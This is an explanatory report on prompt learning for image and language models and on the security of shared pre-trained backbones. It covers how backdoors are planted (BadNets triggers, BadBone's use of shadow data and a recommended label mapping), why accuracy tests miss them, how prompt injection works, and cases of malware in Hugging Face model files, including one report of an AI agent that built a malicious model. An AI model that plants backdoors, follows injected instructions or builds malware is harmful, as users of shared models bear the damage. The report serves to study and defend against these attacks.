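# Security risks of prompt learning on shared pre-trained models

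## What is prompt learning, and what is a backdoor?

Prompt learning adapts a large machine-learning model to a new task by training a small addition to the model's input, without changing the model itself. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model by someone, that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. Prompt learning lets many organisations use one shared model for many tasks, so a backdoor planted in that model can affect all of them.

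### Backbones, fine-tuning and LoRA

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error of each output and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation calculates those directions, working from the output back towards the input. Developers train a large network on a broad collection of data, a stage called pre-training, and other people then build on the resulting model, which is called a backbone. Much of the research on images uses backbones pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

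Full fine-tuning continues training on data from the new task and can change every weight. It produces a separate model for each task. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* that it also risks eroding what the backbone learned in pre-training.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices in each layer. An adapted layer uses W + BA in place of its weight matrix W, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the narrow dimension is 8, B and A together hold 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. *DAgent* (2025) explains that the user can merge BA into the original weights or keep it as a separate plug-in module. Either way, LoRA changes the calculation inside the layers, whereas prompt learning leaves their weights alone and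 changes what passes through them.

### Soft prompts for language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a fixed table. The model converts a written prompt, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", in the same way, so the prompt's author can only use vectors already in the table.

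Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, removed that restriction. They placed trainable vectors, called the soft prompt, in front of the vectors for the text. If the prompt has p vectors and the text has n tokens, the frozen network receives a table of p + n rows and processes it as usual. Training raises the probability of the correct answer by changing only the p prompt vectors, which can take any values, including values that correspond to no word. When the researchers looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to their trained vectors, they recognised class names they had used as starting values, but otherwise found the prompts uninterpretable.

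### Pixel prompts and the prompted model

For image models, the prompt can consist of pixels. The idea began as an attack. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, trained a frame of coloured noise that made ImageNet classifiers count squares. They put a small picture of one to ten squares in the middle of the frame and used the first ten ImageNet classes to represent the numbers, so that "white shark" meant three. One of the classifiers, Inception V3, counted correctly in 99.9% of cases. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, used the same technique as an ordinary adaptation method, which they called visual prompting.

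The whole arrangement is a chain of three functions, which Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BADBONE*, call the prompted model:

F(x) = h(f(g(x)))

Here x is the input image, g adds the prompt, f is the backbone, and h is the label mapping, which translates the backbone's classes into those of the new task. Training changes only g. The backbone stays frozen, and in the simplest version the user fixes h before training starts.

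A photograph of a car from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, shows how the parts work together:

1. The function g enlarges the photograph from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels, the size that the backbone accepts, and adds a learned border 30 pixels wide. The border contains 69,840 adjustable numbers, three colour values for each of its pixels, and is the same for every photograph.
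2. The backbone f processes the bordered image and produces 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet class.
3. The mapping h keeps the first ten scores and discards the other 990. The first ImageNet classes are tench, goldfish and white shark, as *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) lists them, and the first CIFAR-10 classes are airplane, automobile and bird. If "goldfish" has the highest of the ten scores, the prompted model outputs "automobile".

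At the start of training, an image of a car is unlikely to score highly as a goldfish. The training procedure measures the error, passes it back through the frozen backbone to the border and adjusts the border's pixels. After many images, the border makes cars raise the goldfish score and birds raise the white shark score.

According to Elsayed and colleagues, one fixed border can do this for all images because neural networks are nonlinear. In a linear model, the border would add the same constant to the scores for every image, which could favour one class over another but could not change how the model treats the image. In a deep network, the border and the image interact, so the border can change how the network processes the image.

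Prompts work better on some models than on others. Across 12 datasets, Bahng and colleagues found that prompts on ordinary image classifiers scored about 40 percentage points lower than a linear probe, which trains one new output layer on a frozen backbone. On CLIP, a model that relates images to text, a pixel prompt averaged 78.2% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for the linear probe and 86.9% for full fine-tuning.

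Part of the weakness on ordinary classifiers comes from pairing labels arbitrarily, such as goldfish with automobile. In *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022) compared such pairings with a frequency-based mapping, which gives each new class the ImageNet label that the backbone most often assigns to that class's images without a prompt. They found that the best match changes as the prompt is trained, so they recomputed the mapping repeatedly during training. With a ResNet-18 backbone, this raised accuracy by 7.9% on flower photographs and by 6.7% on CIFAR-100.

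Some methods place the learned values inside the model. Xiao and colleagues use "visual prompting" only for changes to pixels, and "visual prompt tuning" for trainable tokens inserted among the backbone's internal vectors, either at the first layer or at every layer. The backbone's weights stay frozen here too, but the user needs access to the model's internals. In other variants, a small auxiliary network generates a new prompt for each image.

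### Learned text context for CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Pre-training pulled the vectors of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart.

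This makes CLIP a classifier for any list of classes that a user can name. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP compares the image with every description. If v is the image's vector and wᵢ the vector for the description of class i, the probability of class i is

p(i) = exp(cos(wᵢ, v)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, v)/τ)

The cosine similarity, cos, is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. The constant τ, learned during CLIP's pre-training, controls how strongly the best match outweighs the others.

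The wording of the descriptions can affect accuracy considerably. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5% on one dataset. Their method, Context Optimization or CoOp, replaces the words around the class name with trainable vectors. The description of a class becomes [V₁][V₂]…[Vₘ][class name], where each V is a list of 512 numbers and all classes normally share the same V's. Both encoders stay frozen. With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat handwritten prompts by about 15 percentage points on average over 11 datasets. Like soft prompts for language models, the learned vectors are not readable as text. For a dataset of pets, the nearest words included "fluffy" and "paw", but the full string made no sense.

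CoOp does worse on classes it wasn't trained on. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposed CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) to correct this. CoCoOp adds a small network, the Meta-Net, which computes an adjustment π(x) from the image's vector. Each context vector Vₘ becomes Vₘ + π(x), so every image gets its own prompt. Training changes the context vectors and the Meta-Net. The table gives average accuracy on the 11 datasets.

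| Method | Classes seen in training | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with written prompts | 69.34% | 74.22% |
| CoOp | 82.69% | 63.22% |
| CoCoOp | 80.47% | 71.69% |

CoCoOp recovers most, but not all, of the accuracy lost on new classes. The comparison somewhat favours the written prompts because they were tuned on all the classes, including the new ones. CoCoOp is also slower to train and needs more memory, a drawback that later work such as *MSGCoOp* (2025) still mentions.

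The formula for the prompted model also applies to CLIP. The trained part g now supplies the text context, and f consists of the two frozen encoders and the comparison of their outputs. The translation step h is unnecessary because the class names already belong to the new task.

### Learned prompts are not instructions

A learned prompt is an array of numbers that an optimisation procedure has produced. Reading it reveals little about its effect, whereas a person can read the more familiar kind of prompt, a chatbot request in ordinary language, and judge whether it looks suspicious.

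Prompt injection is an attack from the chatbot setting. Someone hides instructions in text that a language model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of its user's wishes. The attacker doesn't need to be involved in making the model. Backdoor attacks on prompt learning work through trained parameters, either the backbone's weights or the learned prompt. The trigger doesn't have to contain an instruction and may be, for example, a white square in the corner of a photograph.

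### Backdoors and why ordinary tests miss them

That signal is called the trigger. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes triggers ranging from a few altered pixels to changes that people cannot perceive. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how an attacker who controls the training can plant a backdoor. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them false labels and trains the network on the mixture. The network learns the correct labels for ordinary images and the attacker's labels for images with the trigger.

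One experiment used a network that recognised handwritten digits. The trigger was a small bright mark in the bottom right corner of the image, intended to make the network read each digit as the next one up. On ordinary test images, the backdoored network had an error rate of 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor. On marked images, the backdoored network gave the attacker's intended wrong label more than 99% of the time.

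A user who compared the two networks on ordinary data would have had a slight reason to prefer the backdoored one. More test images of the same kind would not have exposed the backdoor, because Gu and colleagues had checked that the bottom right corner is always dark in the original images. An accuracy test measures behaviour only on the inputs in the test set, so it cannot reveal the attacker's rule if none of them carries the trigger. Similarly, a road-sign detector with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square scored 89.3% on ordinary images, against 90.0% for a clean detector, but labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. It made the same error on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

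For some backdoors, no efficient test can succeed without knowledge of the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor as black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one by submitting inputs and observing outputs. White-box undetectability is stronger, because the algorithm must fail even with a complete description of the model. The paper constructs backdoors of both kinds, which proves that they can exist but does not establish how hard real attackers' backdoors are to detect.

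### Measuring an attack

Researchers usually describe a backdoor with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the attacker's chosen class is "automobile". A backdoored model labels 920 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. The tester then puts the trigger on all 1,000 images, and the model labels 970 of them "automobile", so its attack success rate is 97%.

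Some of that rate would occur without an attack. A model without a backdoor might label 120 of the same 1,000 marked images "automobile", 95 because they show cars and 25 by mistake. Its attack success rate would be 12%, so the backdoor accounts for the other 85 percentage points.

Measured baselines are similar. In one test on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 98.66% with a backdoored backbone and 12.44% with a clean one. When the task was to read house numbers and the chosen class was the digit 1, the clean baseline rose to 22.96%, probably because 1 is the most common digit in that dataset. The choice of test images can also lower the baseline. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests possible triggers on photographs that belong to none of the classes in question, and a class without a backdoor typically scores near zero on them.

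The comparison matters even more when the attacker wants any wrong answer rather than a particular class. The usual measure is then the misclassification rate, the share of triggered images that the model gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report a rate of 94.88% for a backdoored ResNet50 backbone. With a clean backbone and prompt, the model already got 49.20% of the same images wrong, since its accuracy on ordinary images was only 51.58%.

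## Why is prompt learning cheap, and how much does industry use it?

Prompt learning needs few resources mainly because each new task adds only a small file to a backbone that many tasks share. It saves less computation than the size of the prompt suggests, because every training step still runs through the whole backbone. LoRA offers most of the same savings and often better accuracy. By late 2026, IBM and the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, had both dropped soft prompts in favour of LoRA. Research on learned prompts continued, especially for CLIP and for medical images.

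### Trained values and storage

The 30-pixel border from the CIFAR-10 example covers everything outside the central 164 × 164 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so it has (224² − 164²) × 3 = 69,840 trainable values. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25.6 million weights, so training the border changes about 0.27% as many values as full fine-tuning. At four bytes per value, the border takes 279 KB and the network 102 MB. For 100 tasks, full fine-tuning produces 100 networks totaling 10.2 GB, while prompt learning needs one network and 100 borders, about 130 MB in all.

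The difference is larger for language models. A soft prompt of 20 vectors, each with 4,096 values, contains 81,920 values and takes about 160 KB at 16 bits per value. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 GB at the same precision. The table compares both with a typical LoRA adapter that has a narrow dimension of 8 and modifies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Soft prompt |
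|---|---|---|---|
| Trained values per task | 8 billion | 4.2 million | 81,920 |
| Storage per task | 16 GB | 8.4 MB | 160 KB |
| Storage for 100 tasks, with the backbone | 1.6 TB | 16.8 GB | 16.02 GB |

Both methods need about 99% less storage than 100 fine-tuned copies. Choosing soft prompts over LoRA saves another 0.8 GB, which few organisations would notice next to a 16 GB backbone. The difference would matter to a service with a million customers, each with their own adaptation, because the LoRA files would take about 8.4 TB and the soft prompts about 160 GB.

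In image compression, users want different trade-offs between file size and quality, and developers have often trained a separate model for each. Xiao and colleagues describe a 2024 method that instead adds prompts to a single pre-trained compression model. It matched the separately trained models while needing less storage and training data.

### Memory during training

Xiao and colleagues divide the memory used in training into four parts: the model's weights, the gradients, the optimiser's records and the activations. Gradients, which backpropagation calculates, give the direction in which to adjust each trained value. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes. Adam, a common optimiser, records two running averages for every trained value. Activations are the intermediate results the network produces as it processes an example.

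For the 8-billion-weight model, full fine-tuning needs 16 GB for the weights, 16 GB for the gradients and, if Adam stores its averages at 32 bits, 64 GB for those averages. That makes 96 GB before activations. With a soft prompt, the weights still take 16 GB, but the prompt's gradients and averages take less than 1 MB.

Prompt learning still has to store the activations. The prompt sits at the input, so the error has to travel back through every layer to reach it, and calculating that error requires the activations. Xiao and colleagues say that activations typically take up most of the memory when training image models, and that prompt learning leaves this part largely unchanged. The memory saving is therefore much smaller for a network like ResNet-50, whose gradients and Adam averages take up only about 300 MB, a small amount on a graphics processor with tens of gigabytes.

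A prompt can also be trained without backpropagation. BlackVIP, one of the methods in the survey, estimates the gradient from the backbone's outputs alone:

gradient ≈ [L(θ + αΔ) − L(θ − αΔ)] / (2α) × Δ

Here θ stands for the values being trained, L for the error and α for a small step size, while Δ assigns a random +1 or −1 to each value. The procedure nudges all the values in the random direction, measures the error, then nudges them the opposite way and measures again. If the error is higher after the first nudge, it moves the values in the direction of the second. This requires no stored activations and no access to the model's internals, so it works on a backbone the user can reach only through an online service. However, it needs many queries, because each pair of measurements gives the slope in only one direction.

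### Training time and labelled data

Yang and colleagues list saved time as an advantage of prompt learning because the backbone needs no updating. The saving should be modest. For each large weight matrix, ordinary training performs three multiplications of similar size: one to process the input, one to pass the error back to the previous layer and one to calculate the gradient of the weights. Prompt learning skips only the last, so each training step takes about two thirds as much computation, and the saving disappears if the prompt needs one and a half times as many steps.

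Prompt learning may need extra training steps. *PrAd* (Ma, He and Fei, 2025) notes that prompt-based methods are relatively hard to optimise, especially on tasks with long inputs, and generally converge more slowly. It also cites a measurement in which training adapters, which are small trainable modules inside a frozen network, was up to 60% faster than full fine-tuning. Adapters skip the same weight calculations as prompts, so the figure indicates how much training time freezing the backbone can save, but it doesn't account for the slower convergence of prompts.

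A linear probe takes less compute to train than either because it needs no backpropagation through the backbone. The user can run each image through the network once, store the result and train the output layer on that. The probe was also more accurate on average than a pixel prompt in Bahng and colleagues' tests.

Prompt learning can work with few labelled examples, as CoOp did with 16 images per class. A method that adjusts fewer values has less capacity to memorise a small training set. Ma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that methods which train few parameters generalise better than full fine-tuning when data are scarce, but those methods include LoRA as well as prompt learning. A small prompt can still become too specialised, as CoOp did when it lost accuracy on new classes.

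### Serving many tasks from one loaded model

A server that offers 100 fully fine-tuned models must hold all of them in memory or keep loading and unloading them. With soft prompts, it loads only one backbone, and each request arrives with the vectors for its own task. The server can process requests for different tasks in the same batch because they all use the same weights.

LoRA makes this harder. An operator who runs a single task can merge the LoRA matrices into the model's weights, which adds no delay. With several tasks, the matrices have to stay separate, and the server must apply the right ones to each request. Ma and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, which processed 64 tokens and generated 64 more. LoRA took 1.8 seconds for 8 tasks at once and 8.7 seconds for 64 tasks.

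PrAd, the method the paper proposes, uses small trained modules while the model reads the input but not while it writes. The version with LoRA-style modules took 0.51 seconds for 8 tasks and 0.65 seconds for 64. The test didn't include ordinary soft prompts, but they should have a similar advantage because they add no task-specific modules. This advantage is probably smaller in production, since current serving software has routines for running many LoRA adapters together.

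### What each use costs

A learned prompt doesn't make the backbone smaller, so the operator of an 8-billion-weight model must still load and run all of it to classify one sentence.

Soft prompts add some computation because they lengthen the input. A 20-vector prompt makes a 100-token request 20% longer and a 1,000-token request 2% longer. The prompt also takes up part of the maximum length that the model accepts. If the prompt comes first and the model reads from left to right, the model's intermediate results for the prompt are the same for every request, so an operator can store them and avoid part of the added computation.

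According to Xiao and colleagues, adding a border to an image takes almost no computation compared with running the backbone. Enlarging the image beforehand can waste more. When the user scales a CIFAR-10 photograph up to 224 × 224, it has 49 times as many pixels, and a small network designed for the original size would need far less computation. Methods that generate a new prompt for each image also need computation to run the generator.

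### Accuracy compared with fine-tuning and LoRA

Ma and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and prefix tuning on six language tasks, using GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. Prefix tuning is a stronger variant of the soft prompt. It adds trainable vectors at every layer of the model instead of only at the input. LoRA and prefix tuning required storing almost the same number of parameters for each task. Each result is an average of three runs. BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure how closely a generated text matches the wording of a reference text, and higher scores are better.

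| Task | Measure | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | Accuracy | 91.36% | 90.83% | 91.32% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | Accuracy | 81.52% | 80.32% | 68.31% |
| Describing restaurants from data | BLEU | 68.22 | 68.35 | 68.53 |
| Turning lists of facts into sentences | BLEU | 45.33 | 52.07 | 52.95 |
| Translating German into English | BLEU | 31.18 | 29.57 | 16.72 |
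| Summarising news articles | ROUGE-1 | 35.11 | 33.72 | 30.84 |

Prefix tuning did slightly better than LoRA on three tasks and much worse on the others. It trailed by 12 percentage points at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and did even worse on translation, where it scored little more than half as high as LoRA. A user who tested it only on restaurant descriptions would be misled about how well it does on other tasks.

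Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results. First, prefix vectors can influence the model only through its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and this limits the changes they can produce. Second, training may start from a worse position. LoRA's extra matrices can be set to have no effect at first, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original, whereas prefix vectors alter the calculation from the first step.

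These results come from a small model, so they are limited evidence about current systems. Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts caught up with full fine-tuning as models grew to billions of parameters, and GPT-2 Small is far below that size. Ma and colleagues also tested LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, but not with prefix tuning. LoRA's advantage is therefore clear for small models but less certain for large ones.

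Prompt learning for images had low accuracy in Yang and colleagues' experiments even without an attack, although they describe it as competitive. On CIFAR-10, a learned pixel border gave about 54% accuracy with a ResNet-18 backbone and 52% with ResNet-50, whereas small networks trained directly on CIFAR-10 exceed 90%. The description fits CLIP better, since pixel prompts came close to a linear probe on that model.

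### Do companies use learned visual prompts?

Yang and colleagues motivate their work on backdoored backbones by claiming that prompt learning "is being commercially deployed", and they give Landing AI and Amazon as examples. Neither example supports the claim, because both companies use "visual prompt" to mean something else.

LandingAI sells software for building image-recognition systems. In April 2023 it announced a feature called Visual Prompting, and named manufacturing, life sciences, satellite imagery and retail as areas where it had partner users (LandingAI, 2023). The user marks a few pixels in one or more images to show what the system should find, receives predictions within seconds, and marks a few more areas if the predictions are poor. The prompt is thus a set of labels drawn by a person, and the announcement does not describe a trained pattern that the system adds to every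 image. LandingAI's documentation still described the feature as a beta version in July 2026.

The Amazon example is a 2023 AWS blog post, *Foundational vision models and visual prompt engineering for autonomous driving applications*. It is about segmentation, the task of dividing an image into regions such as road, vehicle and pedestrian. The visual prompts it describes include bounding boxes and masks that guide the model to part of an image. Xiao and colleagues classify such boxes and masks as fixed prompts, which contain no trained values.

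The two examples show companies building products on large pre-trained image models. LandingAI says its feature relies on a pre-trained vision transformer, combined with its own technology and models such as Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM). A flaw in such a backbone could reach many customers, but an attack that requires the customer to train a prompt would not work here.

### IBM and vLLM dropped soft prompts

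IBM did sell the real method. Customers of watsonx.ai, its platform for building AI applications, could train a soft prompt by supplying pairs of example inputs and outputs. The page IBM's *Prompt tuning* describes the result as a "prompt vector" that the service placed before the input text, and confirms that training left every layer of the base model unchanged. The company's dated notices in IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* record how LoRA took over during 2025:

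- On 19 June, IBM deprecated prompt tuning, which means that it announced a future withdrawal. The same notice covered two older language models.
- On 1 August, it introduced LoRA in its Dallas and Frankfurt data centres for two models with about 8 billion parameters, and presented it as a way to save resources compared with full fine-tuning.
- On 25 September, it added QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the backbone at lower precision to save memory.
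- On 16 October, it removed prompt tuning from all regions.
- On 24 October, it extended LoRA and QLoRA to Toronto and Sydney.

IBM did not state in these notices why it made the change or how many customers had used prompt tuning. The reason could have been accuracy, cost or low demand. The timing suggests that IBM saw LoRA as the replacement.

The open-source program vLLM made a similar change. In version 0.10.0, released in July 2025, its developers removed "prompt adapters", a feature that let an operator load trained soft prompts alongside a model. They were clearing out code from an older version of the program's core at the time, including a variant of LoRA for long texts, so the removal was not a judgement on soft prompts alone. They kept ordinary LoRA, and in September 2026 the guide to vLLM's current engine listed it as functional but did not list prompt adapters. According to vLLM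 Ascend's *Feature Support*, the version of the program for Huawei's Ascend chips also supports LoRA, but its developers have no plan for prompt adapters because vLLM deprecated them.

Operators may still be able to use soft prompts in vLLM through "prompt embeds", which accept vectors in place of ordinary text. The release notes for *v0.29.0* list support for this feature. An operator could presumably train a soft prompt elsewhere and supply its vectors this way, although that takes more work than loading a supported adapter.

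These withdrawals weaken the claim that prompt learning is popular in industry, at least for language models. They don't reduce the dependence on shared backbones, because 100 LoRA adapters rely on one set of original weights just as 100 soft prompts do. A backdoor in those weights may or may not survive LoRA training.

### Where learned prompts remain in use

Learned prompts remain common in research on image models. MaPLe, for example, extends CoOp's method for CLIP by training prompts for the text and image encoders together. CLIP suits prompt learning because a few trained vectors can adjust every class at once.

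Medical imaging is another active area. Xiao and colleagues explain that labelled scans are scarce and that hospitals use several kinds of image, including CT, MRI, X-ray and microscope slides. Some researchers use learned prompts to adapt SAM, a model that outlines objects in photographs, to outline structures in medical images. Others address differences between sources of images. Fourier Visual Prompting trains patterns in an image's frequencies, meaning its coarse and fine variations in brightness, so that a model works better on kinds of scan absent from its training data. PASS adjusts the prompt while the model is in use, without changing the backbone.

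The survey also covers satellite imagery, robotics, industrial inspection and driving. It states that prompt-based methods are already in real-world use, but it counts fixed prompts such as boxes and masks as well as learned ones. The medical systems described here are published research methods, not named products or hospital installations. They are good evidence that researchers still train prompts on shared image backbones, but much weaker evidence of routine commercial use.

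## How do pre-trained backbones reach their users, and where can an attacker get in?

Hugging Face is the main website where developers share open models. A backbone often passes through several other people between the developer's upload and a finished product, and any of them could tamper with it. Criminals have repeatedly used the site to spread malware disguised as models or hidden in model files. A backdoor in the weights is a separate threat and much harder to find.

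### From the developer to a product

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder that holds its weights, its settings, a description called the model card and sometimes code. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. By 26 November there were 3,273,389, according to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

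A backbone can go through the following stages:

1. The developer trains the backbone and uploads its weights.
2. Someone else converts the weights to another file format, or quantises them, which means storing each number at lower precision so that the model needs less memory.
3. Other users fine-tune the model, add LoRA matrices or merge it with another model, and upload the result as a new one.
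4. A cloud company lists one of these versions in its catalogue. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offer models from Hugging Face.
5. A company's software fetches the model by name. The company trains a prompt for it and builds the combination into a product.

Converting a model to another format copies its weights, so any backdoor remains intact. Quantisation rounds the weights and fine-tuning alters them, which may weaken a backdoor. Prompt learning leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, so the product contains any backdoor that was in them when the company downloaded the model.

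Users rely heavily on repackaged copies. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that three groups that mainly convert other developers' models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, received 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most downloaded original developer.

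Some uploaders openly change how a model behaves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safety restrictions. Anyone who downloads such a model has to trust the uploader about what else changed.

### How concentrated are downloads and reuse?

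About 0.15% of the models on the site received 49.6% of the downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues, who studied the complete download records and counted at most one download per user per day. These 2,875 models, out of 1.88 million, had each been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week.

Most of the rest attract little interest. Wu and colleagues found 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and large enough to contain a real model. Only 66,909 of them, or 7%, had two or more likes.

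CLIP, the backbone used in much of the research on learned prompts, is among the most popular models. One large version accounts for 2.1% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' all-time ranking, which counts only downloads from each model's first year. A copy of a smaller version, converted to the ONNX format, was among the ten most downloaded of the newer models.

Model downloads have spread across more developers. Until late 2022, the 100 largest developers had over 90% of downloads. By early 2024, developers outside the top 20 had increased their share from 20% to more than half. Concentration rose again in 2025, when the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of recent downloads. An attacker can therefore still reach many people through one popular model. Users also depend on a wider range of suppliers, many of them individuals rather than companies.

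The most downloaded models are not always the ones people build on most. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models, found that FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most derived versions, while the most downloaded model was a classifier that detects sexual images.

Download counts are only a rough guide to how many people a flaw would affect. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that a company may download a model once and run it for all its customers from its own copy. Automated software tests, however, inflate the counts of some small models by downloading them repeatedly without using them. The report still found that download counts show the same trends as other available usage data.

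### Why one backbone can affect unrelated users

Suppose a hospital trains a prompt to classify photographs of skin, and a retailer trains another to sort pictures of clothes. They share no data or staff, but both use the same copy of CLIP. If that copy contains a backdoor, both of their products contain it too, and neither organization has any reason to warn the other.

A backdoor in a shared backbone might work against one user but not another. In BadBone, the attack by Yang and colleagues, the attacker prepares the backbone with shadow data that resemble the victim's, so a backbone prepared for skin photographs could leave a retailer unharmed. A task-agnostic backdoor is meant to work against both users.

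Removing a model from the site where it was first uploaded doesn't remove copies that are hosted elsewhere or that users have already downloaded. By 29 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories that Düzgün had found. That same day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that one of the files was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models, where it had 173 downloads. The journalists identified it by its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents.

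### Five points of entry

An attacker can interfere with the backbone, the prompt, the data used to train either, or the inputs to the finished system. Training one's own prompt protects against only some of these attacks.

| Attacker | What the attacker must control | Who is exposed | Does training one's own prompt help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone supplier | The weights that the victim downloads | Users of that copy, or only those whose task the attacker anticipated | No. In BadBone, it activates the backdoor |
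| Prompt provider | The learned prompt | Everyone who uses that prompt | Yes, if the backbone and the new training data are clean |
| Supplier of training data | Some of the training examples or their labels | Users of any backbone or prompt trained on those data | Only if the poisoned data went into someone else's prompt and the user trains on clean data |
| Participant in joint training | Its own data and the updates it sends to the group | Everyone who receives the jointly trained model or prompt | Yes if the group trained only a prompt, no if it trained the backbone |
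| Outsider | Only the inputs to a finished system | Operators who accept inputs from strangers, and people who rely on the results | Not reliably, because the attacker can search for inputs that fool the new prompt |

The "backbone supplier" can be the original developer, someone who uploads a converted copy, or someone who takes over the account that published the model. All of them have the same power over the weights. Yang and colleagues assume the victims have limited machine learning expertise, as medical research institutes and app developers might. Their attacker cannot interfere with the victim's training but can publish prompt learning instructions alongside the backbone. These instructions matter because the attack depends on the victim using the label mapping that the supplier recommends, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize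 the model*.

A poisoned prompt has a narrower reach than a poisoned backbone. Yang and colleagues note that the attack stops working when the victim switches to a different prompt, because the backbone is clean.

The risk from training data depends on whether they train the prompt or the backbone. A user who trains a prompt on 16 images per class can look at every image and check its label. Nobody can do that for the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, and for many backbones the training data aren't available. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but about 39% in 2025.

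In joint training, several organisations train one model or prompt without pooling their data. Each calculates changes to the model or prompt from its own examples, and a central server combines these changes. The other organisations never see a dishonest participant's data, so they cannot check its labels.

### Malicious code in model files

Malicious code runs on the user's computer, where it can steal passwords or give an attacker control. With a backdoor in the weights, the computer does the same kinds of calculation as it would for a clean model, and no extra program runs.

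Developers have often saved models with pickle, a Python format that can include instructions that the computer executes when it opens the file. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes models, discovered by the security company ReversingLabs, that opened a connection through which an attacker could send commands to the victim's machine. The Next Web (2026) explains that the attackers evaded Hugging Face's scanner by compressing the files in an unusual way.

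The Next Web also reports that the security company Protect AI scanned more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. Its scanner can flag harmless files, so the figure doesn't mean that attackers tampered with 51,700 models.

Confirmed cases are much rarer. In May 2026, attackers imitated OpenAI's model for filtering private information. They copied its model card almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository became Hugging Face's top trending model in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The company considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that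 followed one of two automatic patterns, so popularity is poor evidence that a model is safe.

Another fake model, presented as a version of Meta's Llama, contained a password stealer instead of weights. The security company JFrog published the case on 24 November 2026, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises it. An AI agent had built the model, and the stealer took the agent's credentials 14 seconds after the upload. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

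Two days later, Düzgün scanned every public model repository on the site and found five malicious language models with a total of 2,428 downloads. In two of them, the attacker had placed a Windows remote-control program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that software for running models never reads. Düzgün's detection tool can remove the program without changing the weights.

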